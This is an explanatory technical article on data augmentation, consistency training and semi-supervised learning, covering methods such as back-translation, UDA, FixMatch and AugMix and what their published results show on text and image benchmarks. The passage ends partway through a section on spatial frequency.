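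Whether such a swap preserves the label depends on the task. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't affect its sentiment. But if the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them changes the answer. Changing a number can also change the label, as when the "9/10" at the end of a review becomes "2/10".

Ribeiro and colleagues used these alterations to test language systems. When they tested three commercial sentiment services in late 2019, swapping place names changed the prediction in 7.0% to 20.8% of cases. The altered text can also be used as training data.

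### Rewriting with a translator or language model

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. The goal is to change the wording and grammar but keep the meaning. The review might return as "The lead actor is excellent and the film isn't boring." If the translator mistranslates "lead", the result could be "The leadership is great", and dropping the negation would reverse the meaning of the second half.

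Xie and colleagues, who used back-translation mainly for consistency training, controlled its variety through the sampling temperature. A translation system assigns a probability to every possible next word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs give identical paraphrases. At temperature 1 it draws words according to their probabilities, and Xie and colleagues found the resulting text varied but barely readable. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. At 0.8, for example, a word with an 80% chance against a single alternative is drawn 85% of the time. For variety, Longpre and colleagues instead generated six back-translations of each sentence and kept the one that differed from the original in the most words.

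Masked-word replacement uses a model such as BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned to fill in hidden words. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives each word a fixed chance of being replaced by one of the ten words that BERT rates most likely in that position, excluding the original. The sentence keeps its length and usually its grammar, but words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap, so a replacement can change the label. "The lead is terrible and the film is not dull" is as fluent as the original sentence. When Ribeiro and colleagues used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to fill the gap in "I really … the flight", its suggestions included both "loved" and "regret". Their tool CheckList therefore lets a person sort the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists.

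SSMBA, by Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, changes many words at once:

1. Pick a share of the words at random. Hide 80% of them, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% as they are.
2. Let a pretrained language model fill in the picked positions, drawing from all the words it considers possible.
3. Repeat the procedure to get five altered copies of each text.
4. Keep the original label, or let a classifier trained on the original data assign a new one.

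Realistic sentences make up a tiny fraction of all possible word sequences. The first step usually makes a sentence unrealistic, and the second turns it into a similar, realistic sentence, which may not have the same label. If "lead", "film" and "not" are hidden, the second step might change the review to "The script is great and the acting is rather dull."

The pseudo-label in step 4 is meant to handle such cases. It can be a single class or a list of probabilities, such as 50% positive and 50% negative. In Ng and colleagues' experiments on reviews of baby products, pseudo-labels from a weak classifier made the final model worse. But when the classifier was accurate enough, probability labels gave better results than keeping the original label.

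Large language models can also paraphrase a text on request. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) compares asking GPT models for one paraphrase at a time with asking for several at once. The review might become "The lead gives a great performance, and the movie never gets boring." Paraphrasing keeps the meaning and can vary everything else, including the length. The most likely label error is a change in strength, since "never gets boring" is stronger praise than "not dull". This matters if the label is a star rating.

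### How often does the label survive?

To check whether EDA preserved labels, Wei and Zou trained a network on unaltered sentences that stated the pros and cons of products, then plotted its internal representations of original and altered sentences. They did not ask people to check the altered sentences. These lay close to their originals, which Wei and Zou took as a sign that most labels had survived. This is weak evidence, because a network insensitive to "not" would place a sentence close to its original even after the sentence lost that word. Poor handling of negation was common at the time. The three commercial services in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests failed 90% to 100% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

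A human check is available for other methods. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, read a random 10% of their altered texts, which came from news, sentiment and intent datasets. They counted a text as valid if it was a true paraphrase and kept its label:

- Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were valid in 100% of cases.
- Back-translations were valid in 98% to 99% of cases.
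- Word insertions and replacements were valid in 95% to 97% of cases, whether they came from BERT or from a large language model. Most errors involved names.

However, about 80% of the back-translations were duplicates, so their high validity means little. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) reports the same problem with a different translation system. Its back-translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 to the originals, where 1 means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in the same direction. A translation system that changes almost nothing preserves the label, but augmentation then amounts to training on nearly the same text twice.

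### Accuracy gains before and after pretraining

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and a convolutional one, which looks at short runs of words. Neither was a pretrained language model. EDA raised average in-distribution accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. Training on half of the data with EDA gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it without EDA.

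These gains do not hold for every dataset. Ng and colleagues trained similar networks on four sets of reviews, mostly with 25,000 examples per product category or type of business, and EDA lowered in-distribution accuracy on all four. Average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.6% for recurrent networks and from 71.7% to 69.1% for convolutional ones. With SSMBA, the averages rose instead, to 71.0% and 72.1%. EDA may have lowered accuracy because three of the four tasks were to predict a rating from one to five stars, where a small change in wording can change the correct answer, and because the training sets were larger, which leaves less for augmentation to add.

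Longpre and colleagues then tested EDA and back-translation on three pretrained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They used six datasets with at most 8,700 training examples each. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, alongside Wei and Zou's results.

| Model | Pretrained | 500 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | no | +3.8 | +0.9 |
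| Convolutional network | no | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| BERT | yes | +1.13 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | yes | +0.56 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | yes | −0.14 | +0.03 |

The top two rows cover a partly different set of tasks, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. But the augmented models had twice as many tuning runs as the plain ones, which favours augmentation, and it still barely improves XLNet and RoBERTa.

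Longpre and colleagues think that pretraining already provides the variety that augmentation is meant to add. BERT, which benefited most from augmentation, had the least pretraining of the three models. They also examined film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to help with the same difficult texts.

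Back-translation can still help a network without pretraining when labels are plentiful. On 650,000 Yelp reviews, Xie and colleagues used it to reduce such a network's error from 38.4% to 36.7%. Using a pretrained BERT reduced error far more, to 29.3%.

Recent work mostly agrees with Longpre and colleagues. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* describes EDA as better suited to traditional classifiers than to transformers. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* concludes that such simple edits often make large language models worse.

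If pretraining replaces augmentation, augmentation should be most useful in languages with little text to pretrain on. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) tested this on finding names and identifying parts of speech in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Back-translation changed the scores by between −0.35 and +0.17 points. Text generated by a large language model lowered the score for finding names in Fongbe by 1.81 points. Translation models and language models are probably weak in Fongbe, so the languages that most need extra data may also be the hardest to generate it for.

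Better paraphrases have not clearly outperformed simpler methods in English. Cegin and colleagues found that paraphrases from large language models beat BERT's word insertions mainly when each class had only 5 to 20 original examples. The advantage shrank with more examples, and the paraphrases cost about $5 per batch, compared with $0.30 for the insertions. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared six methods based on large language models with a simpler one that adds no new text. The simpler method picks a point between two examples of a rare class in a numerical representation and repeats the nearest real example of that class, so the label is as reliable as the original data. None of the six did significantly better on any of seven datasets, and the gap in favour of repetition grew as the classes became more unequal in size. The language models had only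 about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

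## How does consistency training learn from unlabelled data?

Because a consistency loss needs no labels, it can extend what a model learns from a few labelled examples to a much larger unlabelled set. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned from a labelled review that "great" is praise. If a paraphrase of an unlabelled review replaces "great" with "superb", the consistency loss pushes the model to make the same prediction for both versions. The model then learns that "superb" is praise too, even if the word never occurs in the labelled reviews. Researchers call this combination of labelled and unlabelled data semi-supervised learning.

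### Two noisy passes, averaged teachers and worst-case noise

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, described the Pi-model, which runs every training image through the network twice. The two outputs differ because each pass has its own random shift, Gaussian noise and dropout. (Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training.) If z and z̃ are the two lists of class probabilities and C is the number of classes, the loss for one image is

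L(z, y) + w × (1/C) × ‖z − z̃‖²

For an unlabelled image, only the second term remains. The weight w starts at zero and rises slowly over the first 80 epochs. When it rose too quickly, the network often got stuck without classifying the images in any meaningful way. A network that has not yet learned to tell the classes apart can easily reach agreement.

With labels for 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the Pi-model lowered error from 34.85% to 12.36%. But Laine and Aila point out that another group, using more varied distortions and a different network, had reached 13.60% with the 4,000 labelled images alone. Adding the unlabelled images lowered that group's error only to 11.29%. Much of the Pi-model's 22-point gain therefore probably did not require unlabelled data.

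The output of a single noisy pass is an unreliable target. Temporal ensembling, from the same paper, replaces it with a running average of the network's past predictions for the image:

Z ← α × Z + (1 − α) × z

Temporal ensembling needs only one pass per image, which makes training about twice as fast, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 error slightly further, to 12.16%. However, each target changes only once per epoch, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead of its predictions. The averaged network, called the teacher, can produce an up-to-date target for any image. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, this Mean Teacher method had an error of 4.35% with 250 labels, about the same as temporal ensembling with 1,000.

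Random noise has another weakness. A network can be insensitive to most small changes and still be very sensitive to one particular change, which random noise will almost never hit. Virtual adversarial training searches for that change. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed it a year before the Pi-model. For an input x with predicted probabilities p(x), it computes

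r* = the change r, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, that makes D[p(x), p(x + r)] largest

and then uses D[p(x), p(x + r*)] as the consistency loss. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change that moves the output furthest from the correct label, so it works only on labelled data. The virtual version measures the distance from the model's own current prediction, which serves as a "virtual" label.

Finding r* exactly would be slow. Adversarial training's shortcut of following the slope of the loss does not work here, because D is at its minimum of zero when r = 0, so its slope there is zero. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) approximates r* by a different method, which keeps the computation needed for training within three times the normal amount.

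### Unsupervised Data Augmentation

Xie and colleagues changed the kind of noise. Their method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), alters unlabelled images with RandAugment and unlabelled texts with back-translation or TF-IDF replacement. The objective has two parts:

average over labelled (x, y) of −log p(y | x)
+ λ × average over unlabelled u of CE(p̃(u), p(û))

Here û is the altered copy of u, and λ is 1 in most of their experiments. CE is the cross-entropy, the sum over all classes of −p̃(class | u) × log p(class | û). For a fixed p̃(u), the cross-entropy is smallest when the two predictions are equal. Each training step takes a small batch of labelled examples and a larger batch of unlabelled ones, and adds the two losses.

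The tilde marks a stopped gradient. Both predictions come from the same network, but the training step treats p̃(u) as fixed, so it adjusts the weights only to move the prediction for the altered copy towards the prediction for the original. AugMix can use a loss that pulls all predictions towards their average because the label keeps the prediction for the original from drifting. An unlabelled example has no label to do this, so the prediction for the original serves as the target because it is more likely to be correct.

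Several additions make the method work in practice:

- **Confidence threshold.** The consistency loss counts only those unlabelled examples for which the model gives some class a probability above a threshold β. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and to 0.5 for ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.
- **Sharpening.** Before p̃(u) serves as a target, UDA raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a temperature τ below 1, this makes the target more decided. For images, τ is 0.4.
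- **A filter for relevant data.** Unlabelled data from another source may contain the classes in the wrong proportions or not at all. UDA first trains a model on the labelled data, applies it to the outside data and keeps the examples it classifies most confidently in each class.
- **Training signal annealing.** A large network quickly memorises a handful of labelled examples. UDA therefore ignores a labelled example once the model gives its correct class a probability above a ceiling, which rises during training from 1/K, for K classes, to 1.

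Annealing can greatly reduce UDA's error. Xie and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, of which 2,500 had labels and 6 million did not. The error was 50.81% without annealing and 41.35% with it. The same network had an error of 50.80% when trained on only the labelled reviews, so UDA without annealing seems not to have helped on this dataset.

The filter probably reduces robustness, because it keeps the outside examples that are already easy for the model, which are likely to be the ones most similar to the labelled data. Filtering may not always be necessary. When Laine and Aila added 500,000 random photographs to CIFAR-100, most of which belonged to none of its classes, error fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Restricting the extra photographs to CIFAR-100 classes gave an error of 23.79%.

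### One unlabelled review in a training step

This example uses the review from the previous section, "The lead is great and the film is not dull", without its label. The probabilities below are invented, and the settings, β = 0.8 and τ = 0.4, are those for CIFAR-10.

1. Back-translation supplies the altered copy: "The lead actor is excellent and the film isn't boring."
2. The network reads the original and outputs 0.85 for positive and 0.15 for negative. Since 0.85 is above the threshold, the review counts.
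3. Sharpening raises both numbers to the power 1/0.4 = 2.5 and rescales them. The target becomes 0.987 for positive and 0.013 for negative.
4. The network reads the altered copy and outputs 0.6 and 0.4. The loss is −0.987 × ln 0.6 − 0.013 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.516.
5. The training step changes the weights to reduce this loss. If the output for the altered copy rises to 0.7 for positive, the loss falls to about 0.368.

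If the network had output 0.7 and 0.3 in step 2, the review would have contributed nothing to this step. It might contribute later, once the network is more confident.

The threshold tests only the model's confidence, so a wrong prediction can pass it. A network that responds to "dull" but ignores "not" might output 0.85 for negative in step 2. The review would still pass, and training would teach the network to call the paraphrase negative as well. If a paraphrase reverses the review's meaning, even a correct prediction for the original becomes a wrong label for the paraphrase.

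### Results with few labels

Xie and colleagues tested UDA on film reviews from IMDb with 20 labelled examples, starting from four different networks. The table shows error rates.

| Starting point | 20 labels only | 20 labels with UDA |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 43.3% | 25.2% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Larger BERT, pretrained further on unlabelled reviews | 6.5% | 4.2% |

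The best result, 4.20%, is slightly better than the 4.51% that the larger BERT reached with all 25,000 labels. The comparison slightly favours UDA, because the network trained on 25,000 labels had no further pretraining on reviews. Much of the improvement also comes from pretraining, which reduces error from 43.3% to 6.5% before UDA is applied. UDA then removes about a third of the remaining errors.

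UDA helped much less with predicting star ratings. With 2,500 labelled Yelp reviews and the further-pretrained BERT, it lowered error only from 32.39% to 32.08%, while the larger BERT reached 29.32% with all 650,000 labels. This may be because paraphrasing can change how strongly a review expresses an opinion.

On CIFAR-10, UDA had an error of 5.43% with 250 labels. The same type of network trained with all 50,000 labels had an error of 5.36% with only crops and flips, and 4.23% with RandAugment. UDA's result depends on having many unlabelled images. When Xie and colleagues kept the 250 labels but cut the unlabelled images from 50,000 to 10,000, the error rose to 23.17%.

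On ImageNet with a tenth of the labels, a ResNet-50 reached 55.09% accuracy with standard training and 58.84% with RandAugment on the labelled images. UDA, which also used the other nine tenths of the images without their labels, raised accuracy to 68.78%. The gain was much smaller with all of ImageNet's labels, where adding 1.3 million filtered images from JFT, another photograph collection, raised accuracy from 78.43% to 79.05%.

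All of these tests are in-distribution. In the CIFAR-10 experiment and the smaller ImageNet one, even the unlabelled images come from the same source as the labelled ones, because they are training images whose labels the researchers hid. The 4.20% error on IMDb reviews therefore can't be used to predict the error on reviews of other things, such as kitchen appliances.

### FixMatch: a hard label from an easy view

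Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified this recipe. FixMatch makes two copies of each unlabelled image. The weak copy is only flipped and shifted by up to 12.5%, and the strong copy goes through RandAugment or a similar method and then Cutout. The network classifies the weak copy, and if its top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label ŷ. The loss is then

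−log p(ŷ | strong copy)

If the network gives the weak copy a 97% chance of being a dog, for example, FixMatch trains it to give the strong copy a 100% chance. UDA would do the same if its temperature τ were lowered to zero. Sohn and colleagues compared this hard label with sharpening and found no significant difference as long as they used a confidence threshold. The threshold mattered more, and low values raised error by over 1.5 points.

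The difference in strength between the two copies was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used strong alterations for the pseudo-label too, training diverged early. When they used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes. The method seems to need a weakly altered copy to get a reliable label and a strongly altered copy to learn something new from that label.

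FixMatch's accuracy also depends on which examples are labelled. With one labelled image per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 49% to 85% when the images were chosen at random. Median accuracy was 78% when the labelled images were especially typical of their classes, but accuracy stayed at chance level (10%) when they were outliers.

### How much of the gain comes from the alterations?

The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates from two sets of experiments. Xie and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from an earlier paper, while Sohn and colleagues ran every method in the same code.

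| Method | 250 labels (Xie) | 250 labels (Sohn) | 4,000 labels (Xie) | 4,000 labels (Sohn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-model | 53.0% | 54.3% | 17.4% | 14.0% |
| Mean Teacher | 47.3% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 36.0% | – | 11.1% | – |
| UDA | 5.4% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| FixMatch, with RandAugment | – | 5.1% | – | 4.3% |

Mean Teacher's error at 250 labels differs by 15 points between the two sets, and UDA's by more than 3. Implementation evidently affects the results, so FixMatch's small lead over UDA's own published result is weak evidence that FixMatch is the better method. The gap between the older methods and the two newer ones is far too large for implementation to explain.

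Most of that gap seems to come from stronger alterations. When Xie and colleagues ran UDA with 4,000 labels and only crops and flips, its error was 10.94%, about the same as that of Mean Teacher or virtual adversarial training. Cutout lowered it to 5.43% and RandAugment to 4.32%. In ordinary training with all 50,000 images labelled, the ranking was the same, but the differences were much smaller (5.36%, 4.42% and 4.23%). Stronger alterations can therefore help much more in consistency training than in ordinary training.

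The need for sophisticated alterations is less clear for text. On the Yelp ratings with 2,500 labels, Xie and colleagues measured an error of 50.80% without UDA, 43.38% when UDA replaced words at random and 41.35% with back-translation. Random replacement achieved nearly four fifths of back-translation's improvement. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* found that random word substitution often did at least as well as back-translation.

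*Unsupervised Paraphrasing Consistency Training for Low Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Wang and Henao, 2021) came to the opposite conclusion for finding names of people, places and organisations. Replacing a word can change its label, as when "Levy" becomes "He", which is no longer a name. A paraphrase usually keeps the names but moves them, so the two sentences can't be compared word by word. Wang and Henao instead penalised the model for finding different types of name in the two sentences, regardless of position. With 100 labelled sentences, this raised the F1 score by 11 points over training without a consistency loss, and it consistently beat word replacement. However, the two methods also used different losses, so paraphrasing may not account for all of the improvement over word replacement.

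### R-Drop: consistency without altering the input

A consistency loss can also help when there are no unlabelled data. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* reports meaningful gains from applying UDA's loss to labelled text alone. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, went further and left the input unaltered too. R-Drop runs each labelled example through the network twice, and the two predictions p₁ and p₂ differ only because dropout switches off different units. The loss is

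−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y) + (α/2) × [KL(p₁, p₂) + KL(p₂, p₁)]

If p₁ is (0.9, 0.1) and p₂ is (0.6, 0.4), the two KL terms are 0.226 and 0.311, so with α = 1 the penalty is about 0.27. The gradient flows through both predictions, unlike in UDA. This is safe because both predictions are also trained to match the label.

R-Drop raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT and from 88.93 to 89.73 for RoBERTa-large. These gains may be slightly too high, because Liang and colleagues adjusted α for each task and reported scores on the development sets, which researchers normally use for such tuning. R-Drop also raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 32.44 to 34.68 on eight small translation tasks.

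R-Drop leaves the input unchanged, so it cannot make a label wrong, but it also cannot expose the model to misspellings, fog or other features of unfamiliar data. It may make a model's predictions more stable in general, but there is little reason to expect it to prepare the model for a particular shift.

### How labels spread through a graph

Xie and colleagues explain UDA's success with a graph. Every possible example is a point, and a link joins two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. A component is a set of points connected through any number of links. If all alterations preserve labels, every point in a component has the same correct label, so one labelled example is enough to classify the whole component.

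Ordinary augmentation passes a label only from a labelled example to its direct neighbours. The consistency loss also applies to unlabelled examples, so it can pass the label on from neighbour to neighbour. In an illustration with 15 examples, 4 of them labelled, ordinary augmentation with strong alterations determines the labels of 9, while Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) determines all 15. With weaker alterations, fewer examples are neighbours, and UDA determines only 10.

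The argument leads to a formula for the chance of failing on a new example. Let Pᵢ be the share of the data in component i, and m the number of labelled examples, drawn at random. The new example falls into component i with probability Pᵢ, and all m labelled examples miss that component with probability (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ. Adding this up over all components gives

P(failure) = sum over i of Pᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ

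With 20 labels, the chance of failure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for ten equal components and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, for a hundred. Reducing the chance to 8% with a hundred components would take 250 labels. Better alterations help by joining small components into larger ones. For k components of any size, each term in the sum is at most 1/(m + 1), so k/ε labels are enough to keep the chance of failure below ε.

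Xie and colleagues' proof of this bound treats equal components as the worst case, which is not true in general. With two equal components and 20 labels, the chance of failure is about one in a million, but it rises to 1.8% if one component holds 95% of the data, because the labelled examples may all miss the smaller one. The bound still holds, but rare kinds of example are a bigger problem than the proof suggests.

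The theorem rests on three assumptions about the alterations:

- They preserve the correct label.
- They are reversible, so if x can become x̂, then x̂ can become x.
- They produce only examples that could also occur in the unlabelled data.

The alterations used in practice break these rules. Cutout is irreversible because no operation in RandAugment can restore the pixels under the square. Sohn and colleagues write that heavily altered images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution, and cite evidence that this helps. The graph also probably doesn't explain the IMDb result. Paraphrasing a review of one film will not produce a review of another, so the graph should have thousands of components, and training with 20 labels should nearly always fail. Yet the error was 4.20%, presumably because a pretrained network already represents different positive reviews in similar ways. The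 theorem doesn't account for this similarity.

The theorem also promises nothing under a distribution shift, because it assumes that new examples fall into the components in the same proportions as the labelled ones. If their shares are Qᵢ instead, the formula becomes

P(failure) = sum over i of Qᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ

Suppose a component makes up 1% of the labelled data but half of the data the model is used on. With 20 labels, that component alone adds 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 41%, to the chance of failure. If the component is missing from the labelled data, Pᵢ is zero and the formula predicts failure on every example in it, no matter how many labels there are. By the same logic, unlabelled images from a new hospital would help only if some chain of alterations connected them to labelled images from the old ones.

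## Do image augmentations help against corruptions they do not resemble?

AugMix uses none of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions in training, yet it lowers a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) by about 12 points. This could be because training on varied images makes a network robust to corruptions in general. But it could also be because some of AugMix's operations resemble the test corruptions, in which case the gain might not extend to other kinds.

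### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) briefly fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 network on blurred photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Further training on | Sharp images | Heavy defocus | Camera shake | Straight motion blur |
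|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp images and defocus of four strengths | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp images and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Heavy defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus blur helped against camera shake but made performance slightly worse on straight motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues think this is because defocus removes detail in every direction, while straight motion removes it in only one.

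Training on one kind of noise can give little protection against another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs of 16 broad classes. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, were close to chance on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa, even though the two look similar to people. Even networks trained on eight other kinds of image reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the kind of noise left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise and about 6% for guessing. The networks seem to have memorised particular distortions.

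Training on some corruptions can improve accuracy on unseen ones, although *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) presents it as a general finding that such training fails on them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Across 13 such tests, average accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, presumably because the training images still included two other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose by only 0.6 points, and accuracy on brightness fell by 0.9.

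In the second experiment, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020) added Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and left the rest clean. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos's group had used far stronger noise. Keeping some images clean probably matters too. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation method that sometimes leaves images almost unaltered beat plain training in overall robustness.

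### Minimal sample distance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, began with a toy experiment. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid, randomly altered copies of each training image, using a single type of operation for each network. Then they tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Geometric operations such as shifting helped considerably, while colour changes did not help at all. Shifting probably helped because overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a photograph look like motion blur.

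To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained with only crops and flips. Write h(x) for the values in its last hidden layer when the input is image x. An alteration t is then described by how much it changes these values on average:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

An augmentation scheme produces many different alterations a, and a corruption has many random versions c. One way to compare them is by the distance between their means:

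d_mean = ‖average of f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The minimal sample distance instead uses only the alteration that comes closest to the corruption:

d_min = minimum over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Suppose, with invented numbers, that f maps motion blur to (4, 0) and impulse noise to (0, 4). A scheme that applies motion blur to 90% of images and impulse noise to 10% has a mean of (3.6, 0.4), which is 5.1 away from impulse noise. With motion blur alone, the distance would be 5.7, so the noisy images barely change it. The minimal sample distance, however, is zero, because some of the samples are impulse noise.

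When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures like this one, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero. The distance between means grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted error poorly. They attribute this to networks being good at memorising rare training examples, so an occasional similar image is enough to keep error low.

They found the same with AugMix's operations on CIFAR-10. Training normally draws about 5 million different alterations, but a fixed set of about 1,000 random ones worked equally well. Using only the alterations most similar to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about one point, while using only the least similar ones lowered it by about five. Whether the training set contains some similar alterations matters much more than how often they occur.

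### Does similarity predict error?

Mintun and colleagues then built 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic AugMix operations (five geometric and four affecting colour). They trained a CIFAR-10 network with each scheme and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. They compared the error on each corruption with the scheme's minimal sample distance to that corruption, which they estimated from 100,000 sampled alterations.

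The rank correlation between distance and error is 1 if both put the schemes in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The reported correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and was highest for impulse noise (0.90). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Part of this correlation could come from variety alone. A scheme with more operations is more likely to produce a sample close to any given corruption, and it might also improve robustness for other reasons. But individual operations had specific effects. Adding solarisation brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, and adding horizontal shifts did the reverse.

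Augmentation may help partly by changing the means and variances that many networks record during training and use to rescale their intermediate values. When Mintun and colleagues updated only these statistics on augmented images and kept the weights fixed, a smaller distance between the augmentations and the corruption was still correlated with lower error, though less strongly than after full training.

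These results give less reason to rely on the usual safeguard, which is to remove the test corruptions from the training operations. AugMix, for example, still uses posterising, which Rusak and colleagues note looks similar to JPEG compression damage.

### ImageNet-C-bar: how much of the gain survives?

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on a test with different corruptions. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by the distance between means. These include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the distortion of light through water. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed. The new test, ImageNet-C-bar, is about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose error is 57.7% on the new test and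 58.1% on the old one.

The table shows by how many points each method reduces these errors. In adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues extend their noise method by training a second network to produce the noise that causes the classifier to make the most errors.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
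| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

The figures for the last three methods are approximate because they come from published networks with different training settings. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix gains almost five times as much on the new corruptions. AugMix's operations are much more varied than patches of noise, so they are more likely to include one that resembles an unfamiliar corruption.

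The gains don't seem to be smaller because the new test is harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from sources other than augmentation, such as architecture or more training data. Two did slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and three did better.

The remaining gains may also come partly from similarity, because the new corruptions differ from ImageNet-C but may still resemble some augmentations. AugMix's largest gain, 25 points, is on a type of noise that resembles impulse noise. AutoAugment does best on checkerboards, possibly because its geometric operations, like checkerboards, leave parts of the image blank. Without these two corruptions, AugMix's gain falls from 5.3 to about 3 points, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian perform about the same as ordinary training. On one of the two sparkle corruptions, every method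 still has an error of at least 74%.

Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate corruptions for tuning and for the final test, as with any other dataset. ImageNet-C supplies four extra corruptions for tuning, but they are too similar to its 15 test corruptions.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the same kind of result by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine detail. For each corruption c, they measured the share of its changes that is high-frequency:

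‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

Here H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. The share is high for noise and low for fog and contrast.

They hypothesize that training with Gaussian noise makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies. To test this, they also trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail from every image. If the hypothesis is right, the two networks should have similar strengths and weaknesses. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

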